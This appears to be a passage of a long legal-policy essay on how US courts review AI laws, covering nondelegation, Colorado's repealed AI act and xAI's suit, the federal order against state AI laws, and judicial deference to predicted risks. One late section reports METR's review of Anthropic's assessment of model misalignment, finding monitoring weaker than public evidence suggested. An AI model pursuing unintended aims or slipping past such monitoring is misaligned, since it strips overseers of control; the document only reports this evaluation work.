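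Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its power to make laws, so it must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme under which a federal agency collects money to subsidise telephone and internet service, though three justices dissented. A duty to prevent specified catastrophes would almost certainly be clear enough. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), could invite more argument if a court looked to its stated concerns for guidance. It opens with risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets, and an official could find a reason on that list to block almost any model.

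### Bickel's objection when judges overrule an agency

Bickel's argument depends on a court thwarting an elected legislature, but judges who use these three doctrines say they are protecting one. If unelected officials in the Commerce Department ban a product that Congress never meant them to ban, a court that stops them is defending Congress's decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in his *West Virginia* concurrence that the major questions doctrine keeps important choices with the people's representatives.

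The ruling is also easier to undo than one under the First Amendment, because Congress can amend the statute if a judge misreads "trained using". Even after a nondelegation ruling, which is constitutional, Congress can pass the scheme again with clearer instructions. Bickel saw some value in this kind of decision. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* he discussed *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), in which the secretary of state refused a passport to an artist suspected of being a Communist. The Court held that Congress had not given the secretary that power, and so avoided deciding whether Congress could. Bickel thought that vague delegation broke the link between power and democratic responsibility, and that a court could repair it by sending the question back to Congress.

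Critics reply that judges can also use these doctrines to defeat what Congress meant to do. Legislators often choose broad words because they expect new dangers and want experts to deal with them. A judge who demands a more specific instruction then overrides a choice made by elected officials. Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, accused the majority of making itself the decision-maker on climate policy in place of both Congress and the agency. This is easier for judges to do because the Court has given no exact test for when a question is important enough to be "major".

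A court that sends a question back to Congress may also be deciding it in practice. The Senate's AI talks stalled even though the majority leader took part. One party's objection stopped another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, as Belmore reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). If a court asked Congress for a clearer statute on AI, it might wait years, and companies could release models without approval in the meantime.

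But legislative deadlock can favour either side. If courts let a president find a licensing power in the Defense Production Act, a majority in Congress that wanted to remove it would need two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto. If courts refuse, the president needs a new statute, which is hard to get but does not require two-thirds of both houses. This is a fairly good argument for the major questions doctrine when an agency relies on an old law written for another purpose. It is not a reason to read a recent AI statute narrowly, because the legislators who voted for that law knew what they were regulating.

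Judges who suspect a prior restraint want such a statute to give the official as little discretion as possible, but the speed of AI development is a reason to give her a lot. Congress could largely resolve this conflict by listing the dangers in the statute, such as help with biological weapons, and expressly letting the department revise the tests and the compute threshold as models change. A developer could then argue in court that a particular test measured the wrong thing, and the secretary could not add political bias or lost jobs to the list without a new vote in Congress.

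## Which majority a court overrules

A licensing system for advanced models would probably have to come from Congress, but the AI laws that companies and satirists have challenged so far are state laws. Bickel wrote mainly about a national court reviewing the acts of a national legislature. His objection changes when a federal judge strikes down a state law, because a large majority in one state may be a small minority in the country. Colorado, for example, has less than 2 per cent of the US population.

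### Why Thayer and Holmes treated state laws differently

Thayer exempted federal courts from his clear-mistake rule when they reviewed state laws. The rule assumed that courts and Congress, as equal branches of one government, owe respect to each other's readings of the Constitution, and a state legislature is not a branch of the national government. When a state law might violate the federal Constitution, Thayer thought the federal judge spoke for the nation and owed the Constitution "nothing less than its just and true interpretation".

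A judge who followed Thayer would therefore uphold the safety-plan statute fairly easily if Congress had passed it. If a state had passed the same statute, she would have to decide for herself whether it violated the First Amendment. That looks odd, since the companies and the required words would be identical. Thayer was thinking mostly of disputes about the boundary between state and national power. He had no need to consider a limit that binds both governments, because in 1893 the First Amendment restrained only Congress. The Supreme Court did not begin applying its protection of speech to the states until 1925.

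Holmes gave a more practical reason in the 1913 speech in which he said the Union could survive without judicial review of acts of Congress. He explained that a Supreme Court justice sees how often "a local policy prevails with those who are not trained to national views". He had in mind laws that obstruct trade between states. He did not oppose state regulation in general, and in *Lochner* he would have let New York limit bakers' hours. His argument supports close review of a law that shifts costs onto other states, but it is a much weaker reason for close review of a law that a state applies equally to everyone who does business there.

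Whether a judge who voids a state law is enforcing the will of a wider majority depends on her legal ground:

| Ground for voiding the state law | Whose decision the judge enforces | How a majority can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | That of the Congress that passed a federal statute | Congress amends the statute |
| Burden on interstate commerce | A limit that judges infer from Congress's power over trade between states | Congress permits the state law |
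| First Amendment or equal protection | That of the people who ratified the Constitution and its amendments, as judges read them | Ordinarily, a constitutional amendment |

A judge has the strongest claim to be carrying out a national majority's wishes when ruling that federal law preempts a state law, though that majority may be an old one. Judge Mendez relied on Section 230 in ruling against AB 2655, but Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when deepfakes were not an issue.

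A First Amendment ruling against a state also restrains Congress, so it does not replace a local policy with a national one. Sometimes a national majority happens to agree with the judges. In *Brown*, the Court struck down school segregation in states whose white voters mostly supported it. A little over half of Americans told Gallup in 1954 that they approved of the decision, but a judge could not have inferred that support from the Constitution.

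### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included both deliberate unequal treatment and unlawful unequal effects. They also had to assess risks and report certain problems to the state's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

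xAI sued the attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims and said the law would make developers abandon the search for objective truth to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that Colorado was regulating companies outside its borders, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

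The federal government joined the suit on 24 April. It had never intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene in any equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as of general public importance. Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the intervention the same day. The government relied only on equal protection in its complaint, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes, and left the arguments about speech, vagueness and commerce to xAI.

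The government argued first that a company liable for unequal results would track its system's outputs by race and sex and adjust them until the differences disappeared, so the state was in effect forcing it to treat people according to race and sex. The second argument concerned the law's exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In the Justice Department's press release (2026), an assistant attorney general put the case more bluntly, saying such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

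The first argument would also threaten federal law, which has held employers responsible for unjustified unequal effects since 1971. The Supreme Court has warned that such liability can raise constitutional problems but has not struck it down. The argument about the exemption is stronger, because the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023 and Colorado's definition gave preference to one purpose of discrimination. The state could reply that the exemption kept this statute from applying to diversity programmes but did not protect them from other discrimination laws.

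No judge weighed these arguments. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department agreed to pause the case because legislators were expected to replace the law, and magistrate judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April. His order bars Weiser from enforcing SB 24-205, or any replacement passed in that session, for violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

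Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The agreed pause therefore covered the new law before it had been introduced as a bill. The bill passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, as LawFuel reports, and Polis signed it on 14 May. SB 24-205, the law it replaced, never took effect.

The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and most of the reporting to the attorney general. Instead, a company must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. A rejected job applicant might learn more under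 this law than under the old one, but the employer no longer has to look for discrimination before it uses the software.

### A law that gave way without a judgment

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, wrote that the Justice Department had "won its first legal challenge" in Colorado. That is an odd description, since no court ruled on the law. The Clearinghouse lists no prevailing party, and its docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no request for an injunction. But the law that xAI and the government wanted to stop is gone, so it matters how far their suit was responsible.

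Sources disagree about how much the suit mattered, although the sequence of events makes it look decisive. LawFuel says it led legislators to speed up the replacement bill, and Davis Wright Tremaine counts it among the pressures for change. But Polis had asked for amendments two years earlier. Brianna Titone, a legislator who worked on the original law, told Government Technology while the suit was pending that the rewrite had begun during a special session in 2025. She said the suit "really doesn't have any relevance". Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* likewise attributes the new law to several years of negotiation. Legislators also had to finish the replacement bill before their session ended on 13 May, a deadline that would have hurried them without any lawsuit.

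The suit most likely gave more leverage to people who already wanted a narrower law. It would be hard to show that it did more.

Bickel's theory barely applies to such a case, because elected legislators repealed their own law by huge margins, which appears to be democracy working normally. Hamilton would also have recognised the situation, since he expected lawmakers to moderate their bills when they foresaw trouble in court.

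The threat of a judgment can be less accountable than an actual judgment. A judge has to publish reasons, and the losing side can appeal. A legislature that retreats from a lawsuit doesn't learn which parts of its law, if any, were invalid, and if defending the law is expensive, a weak claim may scare it as much as a strong one. In Colorado, one elected official agreed with the parties suing him to hold back enforcement. The law was due to be rewritten, which gave him a reason to wait, but the legislature had not voted for the pause.

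Counting only the statutes that courts strike down understates the influence of judicial review when fear of a ruling changes a bill, but counting every repeal that follows a lawsuit overstates it. Because Colorado avoided a judgment, no precedent stops its legislators from passing SB 24-205 again if they decide that the new law protects people too little.

The dispute has since moved to the rules that will implement the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In October, Crenshaw (2026) told Weiser's department in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants companies to have at least another year to comply. The time limit for xAI's request will run from the final rules, unless the company drops the case. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the rewrite may have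 made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

### The president's order against state AI laws

The intervention in Colorado carried out a wider policy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill was also discussed but not done. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, describes this approach as a new line of attack alongside the failed bills.

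The order gave five main instructions:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state AI laws.
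- Agencies must look for ways to withhold certain federal funds from states with onerous laws.

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), repeats the president's complaint that state regulation produces "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which start-ups find especially hard to follow. The other agencies moved more slowly. According to Washington Legal Foundation, Commerce's list was due on 11 March but had still not appeared in June. This left the communications commission waiting, and the trade commission's statement was more than two months late. In July the administration published a proposal against state laws that it considered ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the proposal singled out Colorado's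 law, which the state had already repealed.

The order cannot void a state law by itself. Preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law, ordinarily starts with Congress. A statute can preempt state laws expressly, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for them, or by setting a requirement that a company cannot meet while obeying state law. An agency's rules can also preempt state laws, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make those rules. The Federal Communications Commission would struggle to show that statutes about telephones and broadcasting give it such power over AI models, for the same reasons that it is hard to find a licensing power in the Defense Production Act.

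The trade commission's task depends on the theory that when a state requires a model to alter a truthful answer, it requires the developer to deceive customers. Even if that theory is sound, it does not reach AB 2013 or SB 53, which require companies to publish documents, not to change a model's answers. The threat to funding also faces a legal problem, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach conditions to federal money. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected the order to meet legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain.

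### Pigs, pork and the limits of a state's power

Without a federal statute, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws has to rest on the Constitution. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

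The Supreme Court narrowed the argument for using the dormant Commerce Clause against state regulation in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018, about 63 per cent of California voters had approved a measure banning the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers said they could not easily keep pork bound for California separate, so they would have to change farms across the country to satisfy voters in one state.

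All nine justices rejected the producers' main theory, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Many ordinary state laws have some effect of this kind. The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost that claim by five votes to four, and the five disagreed about why. Some thought judges could not weigh a cost in dollars against a moral objection to cruelty, while others thought the producers had not described a substantial burden.

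Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, gave a reason familiar from Bickel, that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives." He added that Congress could set a national standard.

After *Ross*, a developer cannot defeat a state AI law just by showing that it must change a model everywhere to sell it in one state. It would have a stronger case if the law discriminated against out-of-state companies, for instance by exempting local ones. SB 53 does not do this, and several of the companies it affects most have their headquarters in California. The *Pike* test remains available because six justices declined to abandon it, but a company would need evidence of real costs. The cost of posting a summary of training data is unlikely to be enough, but fifty states with incompatible tests for the same model could produce a much better case. Even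 then, it is not obvious which state's law a court should strike down, since each might be reasonable on its own.

### What Congress has and has not done

Congress could end the argument about state power by passing a preemption statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. For three years, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

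Under the draft, AB 2013 would lose its force. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", as Trahan's office put it. Large developers would owe similar duties under federal law, and state attorneys general could enforce them. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the draft set a maximum level of protection instead of a minimum, because states could no longer add protections as new dangers appeared.

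The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would also override state AI laws, as Stan reports, but talks on it stalled in September. That month a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. Smith thinks the change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

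Even officials elected by the same voters disagree about which government should decide. In Colorado, according to EPIC, Polis supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025, while Weiser joined 40 attorneys general in opposing it.

### Asking judges for what Congress refused

Critics can fairly say that the executive is asking judges for a result that elected legislators refused to provide. The Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and within six months the president had ordered government lawyers to challenge such laws one case at a time. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department later also supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban. If the suits succeed, companies will get much of what the moratorium promised without senators casting a vote for which they could be held accountable.

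The charge is weaker for some claims than for others. If Colorado's exemption violated equal protection, Congress's refusal to pass a moratorium could not make the exemption valid, and the government was entitled to say so in court. The president is also elected nationally, unlike a judge or a state legislature.

The Commerce Clause claim is different, because Congress can settle that question by statute and has repeatedly considered doing so. A judge who blocked SB 53 for adding to a patchwork of state laws would be relieving companies of a burden that Congress had considered and left in place. Congress's inaction is not a law, and senators may have disliked the moratorium's length or the bill that carried it. But that uncertainty is a reason for the judge to wait for Congress to legislate, as Gorsuch suggested in *Ross*. The president's election does not authorize him to settle the question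 in Congress's place, because he cannot make statutes alone.

Defenders of the order reply that one large state should not set policy for the country. This is also a democratic argument, because someone in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislature but will use a model whose developer rewrote its safety procedures to comply with California law. Ely worried about outsiders like her, whom legislators can burden without losing votes.

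How much a California law harms someone in Ohio depends on what the law requires. If it makes a developer publish a summary or report an accident, she can read the summary for free and may be safer because of the report. A ban on releasing a model would affect her far more, because a developer might withdraw the model everywhere. Large California companies also protect her to some extent, since they have a strong reason to fight a state rule that loses them customers in Ohio.

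The argument also counts against a court that acts on it. A Supreme Court ruling against California would set policy for Ohio too, and Ohioans did not elect the justices. Ohioans do elect members of Congress, who can write one national rule and change it later.

### Do AI laws express what most people want?

Bickel's objection assumes that a statute represents a majority. Polls give that assumption considerable support for AI safety rules in general. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. When NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters a broader question in early 2026, 57 per cent said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite.

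Gallup's question is the more useful of the two because it mentioned a tradeoff, though a vague one. A person who wants "rules" may not want the twelve disclosures in AB 2013. Respondents also were not choosing between state and federal rules, so the same 80 per cent could include people who would like Congress to replace every state law with a stricter federal one. A national sample also cannot establish what people in Colorado wanted when their legislators passed SB 24-205 or when they repealed it.

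Few voters choose candidates based on AI policy. Smith notes that AI was "rarely the headline issue" in the 2026 campaign. A legislator can therefore ignore a large majority on AI at little risk if the same voters care more about prices or healthcare. Meanwhile, a company that cares a great deal about AI policy can offer the legislator money.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

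These sums are commitments and gifts, so they do not measure how many votes the money changed. But they undermine the claim that AI companies need judges because they are shut out of politics. A law that passes despite heavy spending against it may also be weaker than its supporters wanted. If so, a judge who strikes it down moves policy even further from public opinion than the legislature did.

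*Citizens United* protects much of the spending in these contests, so the Supreme Court has some influence over which majorities form in the legislatures whose laws it later reviews.

### Courts that follow the country, and legislators who follow courts

Dahl's 1957 article offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that judges will persistently defy public opinion. He counted 78 cases in which the Supreme Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law over 167 years. He found that the Court seldom blocked a major policy for long while the coalition behind that policy was still in power. He explained that presidents had appointed a new justice about every 22 months on average, so a coalition that kept winning elections could expect to remake the Court.

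Dahl studied acts of Congress, and his theory is less reassuring for states. It predicts that the Court will agree with the coalition that governs nationally, which may oppose a state's law. The theory is also less useful when no coalition governs. From January 2027, a Republican president will choose nominees and a Democratic Senate will vote on them, while each party is divided internally about AI.

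Friedman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Will of the People* (2009), he argues that the Supreme Court and the public influence each other, and that the Court's decisions on prominent questions come into line with considered public opinion over time. Justices know that an angry enough public can support politicians who want to curb the Court, as some did in the 1930s. This pressure works only when the public is paying attention. Millions of Americans followed the school prayer cases, but few will notice whether the Ninth Circuit reviews a training-data summary requirement under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*. Judges could disagree with the public on that question for years without knowing it.

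Both men still assume a majority that has a view. In *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty* (1993), the political scientist Mark Graber argued that often no such majority exists. When an issue splits a governing party, its leaders may prefer that judges decide it and take the blame. In one of Graber's examples, politicians in both main parties before *Dred Scott* (1857) had reasons to keep the question of slavery in the western territories out of Congress. A court that rules in such a case does not override a clear decision by elected officials, because they have avoided making one.

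Colorado fits this description only in part. Polis signed a law he doubted and left others to repair it, and Weiser agreed to wait while they did, but the legislature finally made the choice itself. Congress fits better. Members who oppose both a moratorium and a strict federal law can leave state rules to the courts and avoid offending either the companies or the voters who fear AI. There is no proof that they are stalling for that reason, and honest disagreement about a difficult subject would look much the same.

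If Graber is right about Congress, a judge who strikes down a state AI law on broad grounds would do members of Congress a favour. A judge who upholds the law, or rejects a weak Commerce Clause claim, leaves them to face companies' complaints about the patchwork of state laws and decide whether to vote for a national rule.

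## How courts judge uncertain and catastrophic risks

When California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, no AI model had yet caused a disaster of the kind the law describes, such as one that kills more than fifty people. Lawmakers had to predict the danger, whereas a legislature lowering a speed limit can count past crashes. A judge who hears a challenge to such a law must decide how much proof to demand, and that decision may settle the case. Requiring evidence of past harm would void almost any law against a first catastrophe, but accepting whatever legislators predict would leave people with no constitutional protection from frightened or dishonest lawmakers.

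Many ordinary laws also rest on predictions, so the Supreme Court has faced this question before. Its answers vary a great deal.

### Video games and cable television

In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from psychological studies. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, replied that a state restricting speech because of its content "bears the risk of uncertainty", so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

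Scalia found the studies weak because they showed only correlations and the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. California's main expert conceded that the same effects appeared in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the state did not restrict.

California had relied on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, in which the Court treated a prediction far more generously. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that the companies would otherwise drop those stations, and that people without cable would have less free television. In 1994 the Court said that legislators may forecast events without complete evidence, but that the government must show the danger to be real, and it sent the case back for more facts. It upheld the law by five votes to four in 1997, on a record of tens of thousands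 of pages. The majority asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether Congress was right. The law's burden was also modest, since about 95 per cent of cable systems did not have to drop any programming to comply.

### Terrorism and TikTok

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal ban on giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government lists as terrorist organisations. An American human rights group wanted to teach one listed group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The government predicted that even these lessons would free the party's resources for violence, give it legitimacy and anger Turkey, an American ally.

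The Court accepted the prediction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it is trying to prevent imminent harm to national security. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that the government had offered no empirical evidence for its claim.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Congress feared that China might use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users. TikTok replied that China had more efficient ways to spy. The Court held that even if China had not yet used the app in this way, TikTok had given no reason to doubt that the government's fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

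Scalia distinguished *Brown* from *Turner* by the level of scrutiny. The cable law in *Turner* applied regardless of what stations said, so it faced only intermediate scrutiny, the test the Court later used for the TikTok law. But the level of scrutiny cannot explain *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the ban applied to speech because of its content and the government won under a stricter test. That case and TikTok's both involved foreign adversaries, and judges have long deferred to Congress and the president on that subject. Congress also made the prediction in all three cases the government won, while a state legislature made it in *Brown*. The Court has not made this distinction a rule, though Thayer would have approved of it.

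This pattern places the heaviest burden of proof on some AI laws whose benefits are very hard to measure before a disaster. A state needs no evidence to require locks on data centres. Congress would probably need only a reasonable inference that some models can hack into power stations before requiring companies to test theirs. But a state that bans chatbots from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus is restricting speech because of its content, so under *Brown* it must prove the danger. Lawmakers also have an incentive to describe any AI bill as a defence against China.

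The virus law could still survive review after *Brown*, because California lost that case on weak evidence of small effects. If researchers gave laboratory tasks to two groups of novices and the group with access to a model did far better, the state would have the evidence of causation that California lacked. The harm would also be much worse than the one in *Brown*, where studies found that children made louder noises after playing violent video games. The state would still have to show that the novices' skill would carry over from the exercise to a real attack.

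### How deference ended in the pandemic

A court's willingness to defer can also change quickly. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift California's limit on worship services, which capped attendance at 100 people or a quarter of a building's capacity, whichever was lower. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an "unelected federal judiciary", which lacks officials' expertise and does not answer to the people, should not second-guess them when they act amid medical and scientific uncertainty. In July the Court let Nevada limit services to 50 people while casinos could fill half their capacity.

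On 25 November 2020 the Court blocked New York's limits of 10 and 25 worshippers in the areas with the most infections, again by five votes to four. The majority wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten". By April 2021 the Court required states to treat religious gatherings at least as well as any comparable secular activity.

The facts had changed in those six months. New York's limits were much tighter than California's, officials had had time to learn how the virus spread, and an "essential" shop beside a church could admit any number of people. But the Court had also changed, with Justice Barrett replacing Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had died in September. Each of the eight justices who voted in both May and November sided both times with the religious challengers or both times with the state, so the new appointment decided the outcome.

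A legislature that relies on an AI emergency to justify a law should therefore expect courts to defer less as the emergency goes on, and the degree of deference to depend on who sits on the Supreme Court. It should also expect judges to compare how the government treats similar products. An order that kept one company's model off the market while an equally capable rival stayed on sale would resemble New York's pandemic rules, which restricted churches more than shops.

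Supporters of AI safety laws can reply that AI differs from video games, cable television and even a virus in ways that justify more judicial deference. Four differences deserve serious consideration: AI companies hold the evidence, the technology changes faster than courts can decide cases, judges lack technical knowledge, and the harm may be irreversible.

### Evidence that the companies hold

A regulator can measure a factory's smoke without asking the owner. Outsiders can also test an AI model after its release, but the developer has the records of how the model behaved in training, how staff use it and what the company's monitoring missed.

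METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of this material than most outsiders. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

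Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but the redactions leave a legislature with conclusions it cannot check.

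The public also cannot assume that a company has read its own evidence correctly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that a model would automate research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Some facts emerge only when a company volunteers them. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that its filters for bioweapons were off in 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

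If a judge requires the state to prove a danger, a company can benefit from keeping the evidence to itself. This problem is worst for disclosure laws. A state may want reports because nobody outside the companies knows how large a risk is, so a judge who first demands proof of the risk is asking for the information the law was meant to obtain.

Courts and legislatures have their own ways to get evidence. A judge can order a company that sues to hand over documents, and can keep trade secrets under seal. Legislatures can issue subpoenas, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full story. Congress also hears witnesses, such as METR's president, Chris Painter (2026), who testified to a Senate subcommittee in September about incidents involving AI agents. AI companies are not unique in knowing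 more about their products than regulators do, since tobacco and drug companies did too.

These powers help less when a company asks for a preliminary injunction before a law takes effect, because the state must then defend the law before it has had time to demand documents. On balance, the companies' control of evidence is a strong reason to uphold laws that require disclosure. It is also a reason to be sceptical when a company says the state has proved nothing. It is a much weaker reason to uphold a ban, because a state could otherwise use its own ignorance to justify forbidding almost anything.

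### Three doublings before an appeal is heard

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, and the appeals judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. That is ten months and twenty days, or about 10.7 months. Dividing by 3.6 gives 2.97, so the time horizon would have doubled almost three times, growing nearly eightfold. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the company filed its complaint, the best model at the time of the argument could do tasks that take a person most of a working day. The judges were still considering only whether to block the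 law temporarily.

Evidence can become outdated during a case. A trial judge might correctly find in January that AI models give hackers little help, and an appeals court might rely on that finding in November, when it is no longer true.

The sum should be treated with some caution because METR's trend is for tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models do worse at tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. AB 2013 is also a poor example of a law overtaken by AI progress, because the dispute, including whether a summary of training data is commercial speech, does not depend on how capable a model is. The speed of progress matters much more to a law justified by a particular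 ability, such as a ban on releasing models that can break into protected computers.

Legislatures are slow too. Colorado took two years to replace its first AI statute, more than twice as long as the AB 2013 case took to reach argument. Courts can also act quickly when necessary. On 18 December 2024, the Supreme Court agreed to hear TikTok's case, and it issued its decision 30 days later, on 17 January 2025, though Justice Gorsuch remarked that he had had little time to form a view.

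Fast progress can also count against a statute. A threshold of 10^26 operations may cover the most dangerous models when a legislature adopts it but miss them two years later, as developers learn to do more with less computing. Fast progress is a good reason for appeals courts to accept current evidence about what models can do, and for trial judges to avoid sweeping findings about what AI cannot do. But it doesn't justify ending judicial review of AI laws, because a legislature's findings go out of date as quickly as a judge's.

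### What judges do not know

Judges have acknowledged the limits of their expertise. In 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Kagan said that its members were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". Justice Breyer wrote in his *Brown* dissent that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say which social scientists were right about violent video games. He would have deferred to California's legislature because organisations of public health professionals shared its concern. Justice Alito, who voted against the California law on narrower grounds, warned his colleagues not to assume that a new technology is just like an older one, and thought legislators might be better placed to judge its implications.

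The Court made a similar point about nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. The Court unanimously allowed this, writing that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". The case involved no free speech claim, so it would help a state or agency defend a rule about conduct more than a rule about a model's answers.

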